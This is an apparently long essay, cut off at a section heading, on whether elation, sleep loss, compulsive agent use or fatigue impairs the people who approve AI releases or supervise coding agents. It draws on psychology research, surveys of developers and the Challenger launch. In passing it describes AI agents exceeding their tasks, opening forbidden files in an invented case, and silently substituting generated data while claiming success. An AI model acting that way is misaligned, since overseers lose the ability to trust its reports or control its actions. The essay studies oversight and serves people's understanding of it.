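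Larger studies mostly find no effect of mood. Marini (2023), in *Emotions and financial risk-taking in the lab*, combined 114 results from 26 articles and found a small average effect of fear but none of happiness, sadness or anger. An average of zero could hide opposite effects in different settings. The experiment with 7,000 people, *Incidental emotions and financial risk-taking* (2026), makes this less likely, at least for ordinary gambles. Its participants watched film clips that made them happy, calm, sad, angry or afraid, then made choices that affected their pay. The clips strongly changed how people felt, but risk-taking did not differ between the emotion groups or between them and a group that saw no clip.

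Alempaki and colleagues ran a series of experiments, with more than 1,900 participants, in which they tried to change how much risk people took by getting them to think about good or bad experiences. They found no systematic effect. Participants who felt better did take more risk, but this is a correlation, and they may have been bolder people to begin with.

Masters and colleagues (2025), in *Do Emotional Carryover Effects Carry Over*, found that emotions carried over into an unrelated task, but only in men. The effect was stronger when the researchers provoked the emotion more realistically and when the odds were ambiguous, as they are for an approver. However, they doubt some of the links that earlier researchers claimed between particular emotions and risk-taking.

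Cues that make people expect a reward may affect them differently from a general good mood. Brian Knutson and colleagues (2008) showed heterosexual men erotic pictures before they chose between a larger and a smaller gamble. The men chose the larger gamble more often after these pictures, and increased activity in the nucleus accumbens partly explained the change, according to *The influence of insight on risky decision making and nucleus accumbens activation*. The same brain region responded more strongly before risky choices in Venkatraman's sleep-deprived gamblers. Experiments on rats suggest that this region helps cause risk-taking, because blocking one type of dopamine receptor there made the animals less keen on large, uncertain rewards.

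The cue in Knutson's experiment came immediately before each choice, whereas a film or a gift creates a mood that may fade. A launch night has many immediate cues, such as new test scores and congratulations from colleagues. But Knutson's experiment was small, and nobody seems to have tested whether good news about a product has the same effect on risk-taking as an erotic picture.

### Recent wins

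Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson (1990) found that people who had just won money were sometimes more willing to gamble. They called this the house-money effect, after gamblers who say they are playing with the casino's money. A loss hurts less if people can subtract it from their recent winnings. A company's head of safety might similarly reason, after a good week, that the company can tolerate a minor incident.

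The effect of recent success depends on how people do their mental accounting. If they add a new gamble to an earlier gain and think mainly about the total, a further win is worth less to them than the first, so they may prefer to keep what they have. *The effects of surrounding positive and negative experiences on risk taking* reports two experiments in which good experiences reduced risk-taking and bad ones increased it. Participants chose between hypothetical gambles with even odds. Some also saw many gambles in which every outcome was a gain, and others saw many in which every outcome was a loss. The change in risk-taking continued after these additional gambles stopped. People who attributed their good experiences to luck also took less risk, although one would expect gamblers on a winning streak to take more.

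A series of wins does not reliably make people reckless. Gains may have less effect on risk-taking when they are hypothetical, but an approver's earlier successes are not money she has won either.

People sometimes cite studies of financial traders as evidence that winning changes appetite for risk through hormones. John Coates and Joe Herbert (2008) followed 17 male traders in London for eight working days, measuring hormones in their saliva. The men made more money on days when their morning testosterone was high. Their cortisol, a stress hormone, rose when their results and the market became more variable. The study did not show a cycle in which winning raises testosterone, leading to more risk and further wins until the trader goes too far, though such a cycle might explain the results. The traders may instead have been more alert on high-testosterone days or expected good opportunities,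 and higher profits do not necessarily mean that they took more risk.

Eduardo Andrade, Terrance Odean and Shengle Lin tested excitement more directly. Groups of participants traded an asset whose expected payout they could calculate, so the researchers could tell when its price rose too high. Groups that watched exciting film clips before trading produced larger price bubbles than groups that watched other clips. This is some of the best evidence that excitement, as distinct from calm contentment, can lead a group to misjudge value.

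The effect does not generalise to every form of excitement. Gotsman, Noussair and Qu, in *Emotions and market activity*, used virtual-reality videos to induce emotions before trading and found no effect on prices. Events in the market, however, strongly affected how people felt afterwards. Similarly, if elated teams at AI companies release their models sooner, the elation may not be the reason, since developers have good reason both to celebrate a model that performs well and to release it.

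Competition may intensify the excitement of winning. Corgnet, Cornand and Hanaki (2026), in *Trading institutions, emotional arousal, and overbidding*, found that bidding in a market increased the emotional arousal that accompanied a winning bid, especially when the purchase was very profitable. The leading AI companies compete with each other, so a breakthrough may also mean that a team has overtaken a rival.

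Relief is another pleasant feeling that could follow a difficult week. *Relief from incidental fear evokes exuberant risk taking* (van Well, O'Doherty and van Winden, 2019) reports that people took more risks once a fear unrelated to the decision had lifted. The head of safety may well have been relieved when she concluded that the 3 bad test runs came from a faulty test. Any relief came after that conclusion and so can't explain it, but it could affect what she decided next that evening.

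### Does losing sleep make people elated?

Tired people might be more likely to overreact to good news. In an experiment by Ninad Gujar, Matthew Walker and colleagues (2011), people looked at pictures that ranged from neutral to pleasant. Those who had missed a night's sleep rated more of the pictures as pleasant than rested people did, and reward regions of their brains responded more strongly. This fits the experiment in which people responded more strongly to rewards after a week of sleeping five hours a night.

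But sleep loss generally makes people feel worse. According to the review *Emotion, emotion regulation and sleep*, people who sleep too little react more strongly to bad events and often less strongly to good ones. *EEG and fMRI for Sleep and Sleep Disorders* describes a study in which positive emotions decreased and negative emotions increased after 36 hours awake. *Decreased Functional Connectivity in the Reward Network* associates sleep loss with irritability and anxiety.

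Both findings could be true, because a person can be in a low mood for most of a day and still overreact to something pleasant. Gujar and colleagues measured reactions to single pictures, while the studies that found a worse mood relied mostly on people's reports of how they felt in general. If this explanation is right, a tired approver may look grumpy and still be too easily impressed by a high test score. However, none of these studies tested whether stronger reactions to pleasant things led to riskier decisions.

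### An approver after a breakthrough

If the affect heuristic is right, the new model's high scores make it look safer to the head of safety, even though the scores measure capability and a more capable model may be more dangerous. If asked how likely it is that the model really tends to open forbidden files, she would then give a lower estimate than she would after an ordinary week.

On the risk-as-feelings account, her estimate of the risk might be the same as usual. She could put the chance of harm at one in five and still approve the release because the figure doesn't alarm her. Three log entries about file permissions don't make the danger vivid, and the harm would fall mostly on strangers. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a study by Eisenberg, Baron and Seligman in which anxious people were more cautious than others when choosing for themselves, but not when choosing for somebody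 else. Fear may therefore do little to restrain an approver even when she isn't elated.

The appraisal account predicts that a team's judgment of a model's risks will depend on what kind of pleasure the team feels. If they understand why the model improved, they will feel certain and in control, and so should be optimistic about its risks. If they are delighted but don't know why it improved, the account predicts that they will be more careful. The closest available evidence is against this second prediction. Lu and colleagues included hope because it is pleasant but uncertain, and expected hopeful people to judge ambiguous events much as fearful people do. Instead, hopeful people were about as optimistic as happy people.

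The head of safety might approve the release to maintain her good mood that night. A gambler can protect a good mood by turning down the bet, but if she refuses the release, she faces two more days of testing and a room full of disappointed colleagues. A harmful release would ruin her success, but the harm would come later. Isen and colleagues cite an experiment in which happy people were less helpful than others when helping would have spoiled their mood, and reading the logs of a suspicious test is a similarly unwelcome task. She would be more likely to hold back the release if someone had just described to her in detail what could go wrong.

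Of the four, the affect heuristic probably fits her situation best, because it is about feelings towards the thing she is judging. The studies that found no effect of film clips or candy are weaker evidence against it than against the general claim that happy people take risks. However, Finucane's participants rated familiar technologies from a few sentences of text. An approver has test results, safety reports and colleagues who may disagree with her, so her liking for the model may influence her judgment less. But she has also spent months building the model, and pride in it could make her feelings more influential than those of Finucane's participants, who were given no reason to be proud of technologies such as nuclear power.

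Her earlier successes are harder to interpret, because they are partly evidence that her company's tests work. If the company has released ten models without serious harm, she is right to trust its tests somewhat more. But she would be wrong to rely on that record when the new model can do things the earlier ones could not. Citing the ten releases would not show whether her confidence came from elation or from good information.

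## Does compulsive use of AI agents impair the people who supervise them?

Some people who supervise AI agents find it hard to stop using them. They stay up late to give an agent one more task, or wake early to see what it has done. The lost sleep alone probably makes them worse supervisors. It is less clear whether compulsive use also makes them misjudge the agents' risks, because the surveys and interviews of 2026 were mostly about how people felt and worked.

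### How an agent could hold its user

A user gives a coding agent an instruction in plain English, and the agent works alone for some minutes before returning a result. The result may be excellent, useless or nearly right, and the user can't predict which. Dhyey Mavani, an AI researcher at Amherst College, calls these results "constant, unpredictable micro-rewards" in LeadDev's *The “just one more prompt” era is here* (2026), an article based on interviews with nearly a dozen developers.

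Asking an agent to try again takes only another sentence. Programmers used to stop for the night when they got stuck, but agents remove many of these stopping points. Bhavin Sheth, who runs a software company, told LeadDev that he would set out to finish one more thing and carry on until the early morning. Failures don't necessarily discourage people either. Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI, said on the podcast No Priors in March 2026 that an agent's failure feels like "a skill issue". The user concludes that better instructions would have worked, and so has a reason to try again.

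Agents also keep working after their users go to bed. Karpathy left one to improve the training of a small language model overnight, and it found settings that he had missed despite two decades of experience. After a result like that, a night without a running agent can seem wasted. In *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast*, the programmer Simon Willison describes people who stay up an extra half hour to start more tasks and then wake at four in the morning.

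Subscriptions also add pressure, because they often limit how much a person can use an agent in a given period. Karpathy said he feels nervous when he has some of his subscription left, much as he did as a PhD student when his graphics processors were idle. Naz Avo, the founder of another software company, told LeadDev that he had skipped sleep because he hadn't yet reached his daily limits.

Users often compare working with AI agents to playing a slot machine, which pays out after an unpredictable number of plays. B. F. Skinner and other psychologists showed in the last century that animals respond quickly and steadily when they get food on much the same schedule. When the food stops, these animals also take longer to give up than animals that used to get food after every response.

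Unlike slot machines, which lose players money on average and don't reward practice, agents often produce something useful, and people get better at using them, so carrying on may be a sensible choice. A spin also takes only seconds, whereas Karpathy described agent runs of about 20 minutes, and delayed rewards usually influence behaviour less. Running many agents at once shortens the wait. With ten agents on 20-minute tasks, one finishes every two minutes on average. Fishing and laboratory research also reward people unpredictably, yet most people who do them can stop. Unpredictable rewards may contribute to compulsive use, but they don't explain why only some users develop it.

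### Four accounts from 2026

The account that comes closest to compulsive use is from Garry Tan, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. In SXSW's *A Conversation with Garry Tan* (2026), he said he was sleeping about four hours a night. He had gone to bed at four that morning and got up at eight, although he wanted to sleep longer, because he was eager to see what his ten agents had done. In another interview, quoted in Traces' *Creator of Claude Code*, he said he was "very addicted" to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and that it had taken away his sleep for about three weeks. In some of the sleep experiments, several nights of about four hours' sleep affected people's decisions.

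Karpathy said on a podcast that he was often in a "state of AI psychosis", meaning that he was constantly trying to find out what agents could do and was anxious about falling behind. The host recalled him saying that he had to work with agents for 16 hours a day. But he didn't mention trying to stop, or any harm to his health, so his account doesn't clearly describe compulsive use. He also remained cautious in some ways. He let an agent control his lights, heating and security camera, but didn't give it full access to his email and calendar because he was "still a little bit suspicious" about security and privacy.

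Steve Yegge, a veteran programmer and blogger, describes exhaustion as well as excitement. LeadDev reports that in his February essay *The AI Vampire*, he called coding with agents "genuinely addictive" and wrote that he suddenly falls asleep after long sessions. According to Willison (2026), Yegge now needs more sleep than before and considers four hours of this work a day a more realistic pace. Tan and Yegge may be describing different stages of the same habit, or they may react to it differently.

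The account most directly about oversight is *Chasing the Karpathy Peak (and Falling Off Slop Cliff)* (Jiralerspong, 2026), a stylised version of something that happened to Jiralerspong while he was using agents for AI research. The researcher in the story checks everything at first, but the agent gets so much right that checking begins to feel like a waste of time. He goes from one experiment a day to ten, and his method beats the existing one by 15%. Then a friend asks which dataset he used, and he doesn't know. The agent couldn't get the real data and had generated its own, with only 5 distinct examples among 1,000. Jiralerspong calls this "Slop Cliff", the point where a person's real productivity drops while they feel more productive than ever.

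Automation bias can explain this mistake without craving. The researcher stopped checking because the agent had seemed reliable, and a well-rested person who had no trouble closing the laptop could do the same. His excitement may have made the mistake worse. When he first learned that the data were artificial, he told himself that everyone uses artificial data these days. The head of safety in the invented case similarly decided that her three bad test runs came from a faulty test.

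All four work with AI and discuss it publicly, where dramatic stories attract more attention than dull ones. Srinivasa Desikan (2026), in *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires*, warns that the best-known accounts come mainly from companies that sell the tools and from engineers with the most to gain. They are therefore a poor guide to the average developer's experience. But approvers at AI companies are also senior and have easy access to agents, so these accounts may be closer to their experience.

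### Why psychiatrists use "AI psychosis" differently

Psychiatrists do not recognise "AI psychosis" as a diagnosis, and those who use the term mean psychotic symptoms rather than compulsive use. In the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?*, the psychiatrist Ragy Girgis discusses it as a name for delusions in people who use chatbots. *Reports of 'AI psychosis' in patients are emerging* (Hudon, 2026) calls it shorthand for psychotic symptoms. John Torous, a psychiatrist in Boston, considers even this use too broad. He told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that the patients he and his colleagues see seem very different from those described in the press, and he and his coauthors argue that the label covers several distinct phenomena.

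Neither Karpathy nor Tan described a delusion. Tan said he had "cyber psychosis" and guessed that a third of the chief executives he knows had it too, but DevStyleR reports that he was joking. The difference between delusion and compulsion matters for oversight as well as for medicine, because a deluded approver would believe false things about the model, while a compulsive user may understand it perfectly well and still be unable to stop using it at bedtime.

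Some people use "AI psychosis" to mean only overconfidence. Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, says that chief executives are especially prone to it because they see an agent's first impressive result but not the work that remains (Angelo, 2026, *Sweeping Silicon Valley layoffs are proof that tech CEOs are suffering*). He advises them to use AI much more, which would be bad advice for someone who uses it compulsively.

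Gambling disorder and gaming disorder are closer medical comparisons. The World Health Organization recognises both and defines them by impaired control and continuing the behaviour despite harm, normally over at least 12 months. Tan said he was about 55 days into his new way of working. The organisation has no equivalent diagnosis for AI agents, so researchers who want to count compulsive users have to devise their own measure.

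### How common is compulsive use?

In July 2026, Coddy Tech, a company that teaches people to code, surveyed 305 developers who used AI coding tools at least weekly (Spektor, 2026, *The AI Coding Addiction Report*). Of these, 43% had kept coding with AI after hours when they had planned to stop, and 32% had delayed or skipped sleep to keep working. Senior developers were the most likely to have delayed or skipped sleep, at 40%.

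Neither figure alone is enough to show compulsive use. Spektor doesn't say how many of these developers reported both overrunning their plans and losing sleep. The share is at most 32% and may be much lower. The survey also doesn't distinguish someone who did this once from someone who does it every night.

Coddy classified 41% of the developers as "Hooked" because they reported at least three of four signs, such as losing track of time or telling themselves they would run one more iteration. The company made up this test, and people absorbed in a novel might also meet its threshold. The report ends by recommending Coddy's own courses to readers worried about their habits. Its headline figure, that 80% have felt dependent on AI, includes anyone who has felt this way even once, and only 25% wished they could cut back.

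Some of these late nights may have been worthwhile. Among the "Hooked" developers, 29% said AI had helped them get a raise, compared with 5% of the others. Half of all respondents said their employers now expect more output because of AI, so some developers may have stayed up to meet a deadline. For oversight, it matters most whether compulsive users check the AI's work less. Coddy found that 71% of developers had released AI-generated code they didn't fully understand at least once, but Spektor doesn't say whether this was more common in the "Hooked" group.

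Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months studying an American technology company with about 200 employees. They visited two days a week to watch people work and conducted about forty interviews, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*. Laura Counts reports for the university that employees worked faster, took on more kinds of task and worked during more hours of the day, often without being asked. Willison (2026) reports that they also ran several agents at once and revived tasks they had long put off.

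This suggests that agents can extend the working day even when a manager doesn't demand it. But the study covered only one company, and an ambitious employee who works late by choice is not a compulsive user. The study is better evidence of longer and busier days than of compulsive use, and such days can tire people whether or not they feel a craving.

### Fatigue from supervising agents

The Boston Consulting Group (BCG) surveyed 1,488 full-time workers at large American companies for an article in *Harvard Business Review*. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), the researchers asked whether using or overseeing AI tools too much had ever left them mentally tired. Of those who used AI, 14% said yes. The question combines a symptom with its supposed cause, so respondents could not report the fatigue without also attributing it to AI.

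Tools that needed continuous monitoring were the most draining, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026). In *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, Rogelberg (2026) writes that workers whose use of AI required more oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more fatigue and 19% more information overload. But jobs with more oversight may be harder for other reasons, and BCG's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* concludes only that AI tools "may be causing" the exhaustion. According to ITPro, the exhaustion affected 18% of software engineers and around 9% of managers and leaders, so it may affect supervisors more than approvers.

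*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about supervisors. In its survey of 203 developers, conducted in August and September, 83% said agents had reduced their workload, but 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding, and 101 reported both. Developers most often found it demanding to understand code they hadn't written and to track changes across files, sessions or agents. These findings can both be true if agents take over the routine work, leaving developers with less to do but a larger share of difficult tasks.

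Wu and colleagues also asked how often developers approved seven types of action without looking closely. Sixty-four percent often did so for at least one type. The share was lowest for letting an agent read passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for letting it use the internet and outside services (36%). Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

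Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers more careful either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems were also less careful than the others about six of the seven types of action.

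These answers describe habits, which people may misremember. Approving quickly also isn't always a mistake, since there is little reason to study a familiar, harmless command for the twentieth time. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Perhaps they had stopped reading each request and started watching the agent's work instead. A member of the Claude Code team told Willison that she used to read every permission request carefully and often refused, but delegates more now that the models have improved.

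Supervisors who skip requests make a different kind of error from those who read them badly. The rested supervisor described earlier reviews 100 requests, of which 20 are unsafe, and blocks 16 of the unsafe ones and 8 of the safe ones. If she reads only half of the requests, chosen without regard to danger, and approves the rest, she blocks about 8 unsafe requests and 4 safe ones, so her misses rise from 4 to 12. Her judgment of the requests she reads is as good as before, although blocking fewer requests of both kinds makes it look as if she has raised her threshold for blocking. Telling her to be stricter would not help with the requests she never reads.

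It is uncertain how much fatigue contributes to this. Half of the developers agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding tended to agree more strongly, but the correlation was only 0.22. Causation may also run the other way, since approving code they don't fully understand could make later requests harder to handle. Wu and colleagues did not measure whether people read less closely as requests add up during a session, and propose this as a question for later research.

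An experiment with simulated drones suggests that tired supervisors don't always defer to a machine. For two hours, 131 psychology students monitored four drones while software recommended answers to two kinds of task. In the harder one, they had to check whether the software had correctly told enemy tanks from friendly ones. Its recommendations were right 60% of the time for one group and 87% for the other. The students relied on the software too much at first and too little by the end, although the researchers had expected tired students to accept more of its recommendations.

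In the group with the less reliable software, accuracy on the harder task held up for about 45 minutes, declined over the next hour, and recovered in the last 15 minutes, perhaps because the students knew they were nearly done. They also left more images unexamined after the first 45 minutes. Fatigue therefore seemed to make them less attentive but not more trusting of the software.

The result may not carry over to people who supervise coding agents. The students in the drone simulation could accept or reject a recommendation with one click. A developer who rejects an agent's request may have to explain why and then wait for another attempt, so approving is easier. If tired people mainly try to save effort, the same fatigue could lead them to ignore the software in a drone simulation but approve everything a coding agent asks for.

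### What gambling, gaming and social media can tell us

People with gambling disorder, like sleep-deprived people, tend to do worse than others on the Iowa Gambling Task. Some studies have found similar differences among people who play video games or use social media excessively. These findings might suggest that a compulsive habit damages a person's judgment of risk.

Most of this research compares people who already have a compulsive habit with people who don't, so it can't show that the habit impairs their decisions. Someone who is bad at learning from losses may be more likely to become a compulsive gambler, or impulsiveness could cause both the poor learning and the gambling. Stronger evidence about cause comes from patients with Parkinson's disease, some of whom began gambling compulsively after taking drugs that imitate dopamine and often stopped once doctors reduced the dose. Those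 cases show that a change in the brain's reward system can produce compulsive behaviour, but not that the behaviour then makes a person's other decisions worse.

Experimenters can't ethically make people compulsive, but they can ask heavy users to stop. Researchers have randomly assigned people to give up Facebook for several weeks, though they mainly measured well-being, political attitudes and knowledge of the news. If quitting changed how people performed on gambling tasks, that would be only indirect evidence about AI. It would be more useful to know whether compulsive gamblers underestimate the harm that slot machines do. They might underestimate it because they enjoy the machines, or they might understand it better than other people do.

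### From using an agent to judging it

Compulsive use could distort an approver's judgment of a system even if she sleeps well. If she greatly enjoys using the system, the affect heuristic predicts that it will look safer to her. She may also find it harder to think badly of a system whose approval she wants. Karpathy said he felt he was trying to earn Claude's praise, which he found "really weird". Finally, she may have a personal stake in the decision, because if she blocks a model, she might have to stop using it herself.

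Heavy use may also improve the head of safety's judgment. Someone who works with an agent every day sees it misunderstand instructions, exceed its task and claim to have finished when it hasn't. An approver who has read only the test results may never learn how often these failures happen. Levie complains that chief executives use AI too little to notice its failures. The head of safety may have learned things from her evenings with the model that her colleagues didn't know, even though she lost sleep.

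None of the surveys or accounts from 2026 tested which effect is stronger. Compulsive users weren't asked to judge the risks of the AI system they use, so their judgments couldn't be compared with other people's. A fair test would compare compulsive users with people who use the system just as much but can stop when they intend to, so that the results don't confuse the effects of compulsion with those of experience. Both groups would review the same cases, some of them known to be unsafe, and the researchers would count misses and false alarms. They would also need to record sleep, because lost sleep might explain a difference between the groups.

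After a couple of months of late nights, Avo made a rule to close his laptop by six in the evening, and he told LeadDev that his decisions were noticeably better the next day. He may have been right, but he expected an improvement and had nobody to compare himself with. The rule also changed both his working hours and his use of AI, so even if his decisions did improve, it is unclear whether the agents had impaired his judgment or he had just needed rest.

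## Has the condition of approvers affected real decisions?

Tired people have made decisions that ended in disaster, but it is hard to show that tiredness was the reason. In the best-documented case, the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, some of the managers had slept very little. They had also spent years getting used to the defect that destroyed the shuttle, and this explains more of what they did. Researchers have since analysed many thousands of decisions by judges, doctors and nurses, and several of these studies seem to show judgment changing as people tire. But one group, which planned a very large study to rule out other explanations, found no such change over a working day.

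### The Challenger teleconference

On January 27, 1986, crosswinds forced NASA to postpone Challenger's launch for the fourth time, and managers rescheduled it for the next morning. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in NASA's history of its Marshall Space Flight Center, describes what followed. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, feared that the freezing temperatures forecast overnight would stiffen the O-rings, the rubber seals in the boosters' joints, and let hot gas escape. In a teleconference that began at 8:45 p.m., they advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. The forecast for launch time was 29°F (−2°C). Managers at Marshall, which was in charge of the boosters, disputed the evidence, and Thiokol's senior managers then overruled their engineers. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off,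 killing all seven people on board.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident looked into how much the managers had slept. Its staff interviewed participants at Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center and reconstructed their activities over the previous five days. Because of the cancelled launch, some key managers had slept very little the night before the teleconference or had been on duty for a long time after getting up early. The staff wrote in an appendix that irregular hours and lack of sleep "may have contributed significantly to the atmosphere of the teleconference". The Commission avoided drawing specific conclusions about the effect on managers' judgment, but recommended that NASA evaluate its work schedules.

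Some later writers have been less cautious. *The effect of sleep restriction on cognitive performance in elite cognitive performers*, a review of sleep research, lists the launch decision among catastrophes that "involved human errors linked to sleep loss". It quotes the appendix on the managers' minimal sleep but omits the alternative that follows, that they had got up early.

The sleep evidence also has gaps. The staff's memo on the interviews is dated April 22, almost three months after the accident, so managers may have had to remember ordinary nights from weeks before. The interviews covered Marshall and Kennedy, but not the Thiokol managers in Utah who reversed the recommendation.

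Nobody told the most senior approvers about the engineers' objection, so more sleep would not have helped them. The Presidential Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. Stanley Reinartz, who managed shuttle projects at Marshall, testified that he had decided not to take the matter to the next level, although his deputy had suggested it. In experiments, people short of sleep avoid this sort of optional effort. But reviews at Reinartz's level did not usually include more senior officials, so he may have been following normal practice.

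### An error at the end of a night shift

Three weeks earlier, fatigue had played a clearer part in a near miss at Kennedy. On January 6, less than five minutes before the planned launch of another shuttle mission, 61-C, a faulty switch on a valve produced error messages that the console operators misunderstood. They pressed "Continue", which opened the wrong valves and drained 18,000 pounds (about 8 tonnes) of liquid oxygen from the shuttle's fuel tank. They should have overridden the automatic sequence and closed the next valve by hand. The countdown stopped 31 seconds before lift-off because the temperature at the engine inlets had dropped below its limit, and nobody realised until then that oxygen had been lost.

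The operators were eleven hours into their third straight 12-hour night shift. Lockheed, the contractor that investigated the error, named their fatigue as one of the major causes, according to the Commission's staff. But Lockheed also blamed the display's design, inadequate training, poor communication and too few staff, so a rested operator might have misread the display too.

The operators' job was more like a supervisor's than an approver's. They had to interpret an unexpected message at about seven in the morning and respond within moments. The managers at the teleconference had hours to discuss their decision, and any of them could have asked for more time.

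Fatigue was common at Kennedy that winter. The Commission's staff analysed more than 41,000 weekly time cards and found one team leader who had worked 26 days in a row, five of them for 16 hours. But the Commission concluded that preparations at the launch site played no part in the accident. If many people are tired, investigators of any disaster will find tired people among those involved, as they would have before successful launches. The managers' short night is therefore weak evidence that tiredness affected their decision, unless they usually slept better before making good ones.

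Two senior managers at Kennedy told the Commission that the centre kept overtime records for accounting and had no system for monitoring overtime as a safety matter. One of them relied on supervisors to notice when someone was working too much, and added that employees "are not bashful; they get tired". The staff thought that excitement before a launch could make up for fatigue only up to a point, but they did not know how far.

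### Years of accepting the defect

The sociologist Diane Vaughan explains the Challenger decision without relying on fatigue. She began by looking for misconduct, as Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* recounts, and examined three decisions that appeared to break NASA's rules. All of them turned out to comply with the rules. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she attributes the accident to three features of the organisation, none of which she thinks would have been enough alone:

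- Normalisation of deviance: engineers and managers came to see damage to the O-rings as normal, because shuttles kept returning safely in spite of it.
- A culture of production: compromises between cost, schedule and safety were part of everyday work.
- Structural secrecy: details disappeared as information moved up the hierarchy, so senior people could not see how serious a problem was.

The history of the O-rings supports her. After a seal failed on a flight in 1985, NASA imposed a formal constraint on further launches. The Presidential Commission found that Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. Mulloy later admitted that people had come to expect O-ring erosion and so no longer treated it as an anomaly they had to resolve before the next flight. O-rings were damaged on mission 61-C, but at the January 15 review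 that certified Challenger as ready, Mulloy reported that 61-C had had no anomalies.

Each safe return seems to have raised the amount of evidence managers required to stop a launch. By January 27, Thiokol's engineers needed very strong evidence, and they didn't have it in a usable form. When someone asked the O-ring specialist Roger Boisjoly to quantify his concerns, he said he couldn't.

Thiokol's charts did not plot O-ring damage against temperature, although the data existed. According to *The Challenger Accident*, field-joint O-rings had had problems on all four flights below 63°F, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with problems would have been about 1 in 300 (35 of the 10,626 ways to choose four flights from 24). Tiredness on one evening can't explain why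 nobody had made this comparison in the preceding year.

Knowing how the same managers reacted to warnings when they were rested would help tell the two explanations apart. If fatigue was the main problem, their strictness should have varied with their sleep, whereas if Vaughan is right, they should have become steadily more lenient about the O-rings regardless of sleep. Mulloy granted the six waivers over several months, which fits her explanation better. But Thiokol had never recommended against a launch before, so nobody can compare the managers' response that night with their response to a similar warning when they were rested.

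Investigators could also have checked whether the teleconference participants who had slept least were the most eager to launch. However, the managers who had got up early for the cancelled launch were probably also those most responsible for launching the shuttle, so even a strong link between lost sleep and support for launching might reflect their jobs rather than their lack of sleep.

Fatigue and normalisation may also have combined. In some of the experiments on short sleep, people gave less weight to new evidence and more to what they already had reason to believe. The managers believed the joints were safe, and the engineers' warning was new evidence that they were not. If the same effect occurred at Marshall, lack of sleep would have made an existing mistake harder to correct. But the mistake was already several years old, and the managers might well have launched even after a full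 night's sleep.

### The judges' lunch break

A single disaster can't show what people would have decided in a better condition, so researchers have studied jobs in which the same people make many similar decisions every day. The most famous of these studies, *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), analysed 1,112 rulings, mostly on parole requests, that eight experienced Israeli judges made over 50 days. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end. After a break, the rate returned to about 65%.

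Danziger and colleagues suggest that repeated decisions tired the judges, who then chose the easier option of leaving the prisoner's situation unchanged. Refusals did take less time, averaging 5.2 minutes against 7.4 for approvals, and their written verdicts were about half as long. But the researchers didn't measure the judges' fatigue or mood, and couldn't tell whether food or rest made the difference after a break. The fall to almost zero also depends on a few unusually long sessions. In the first 80% of cases in each session, the approval rate fell by about 45 percentage points instead of 65.

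The order of the cases may explain part of the drop. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and learned that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session. These prisoners were also less likely to get parole. The judges tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, so the timing of breaks was not arbitrary. Danziger and colleagues replied that the downward trend remained after they adjusted for legal representation. According to Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, they did not report whether the trend was as steep after the adjustment.

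Glöckner doubts that fatigue could have such a large effect. The drop from 65% to about 5% corresponds to 1.96 standard deviations. When 23 laboratories tested whether using self-control on one task makes people worse at the next, they found an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations, which was indistinguishable from zero.

He also showed that a judge who never tires could produce much of the same pattern. Suppose she has five minutes left before lunch and avoids starting a case that she can't finish in time. In Glöckner's simulation, 12% of the requests she would grant are short enough to fit, compared with 46% of those she would refuse. She grants 36% of all requests. Among those that still fit before lunch, the share she grants is:

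(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 0.13

Her approval rate drops from 36% to 13%, although she is no stricter than before. The longer cases, which she is more likely to grant, move to the start of the next session and raise the approval rate there.

This explanation works only if judges could guess how long the next case would take. Danziger and colleagues say judges did not know the details in advance, but Glöckner thinks the amount of paperwork or the presence of a lawyer might have given them an idea. He acknowledges that his simulation doesn't account for everything. The simulated sessions began with an approval rate of about 45%, not 65%, and judges would have had little reason to postpone cases overnight, so the high rate first thing in the morning is hard to explain. He estimates planning around breaks could account for a drop of 15 to 45 percentage points. Fatigue may still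 have some effect, but probably a much smaller one than the famous figure suggests.

Danziger and colleagues asked 16 members of parole boards whether the order of cases affected rulings, and 15 said it did not. If the effect was real, these answers suggest that people can work beside a tired judge every day without noticing a large change in the judge's decisions. The board members were largely right if the effect came mostly from scheduling.

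Even if the effect is real, we can't infer from it whether a tired approver at an AI company would be too strict or too lenient. A judge can save effort by refusing, but for the head of safety in the invented case, approving was easier.

### Doctors and nurses late in a shift

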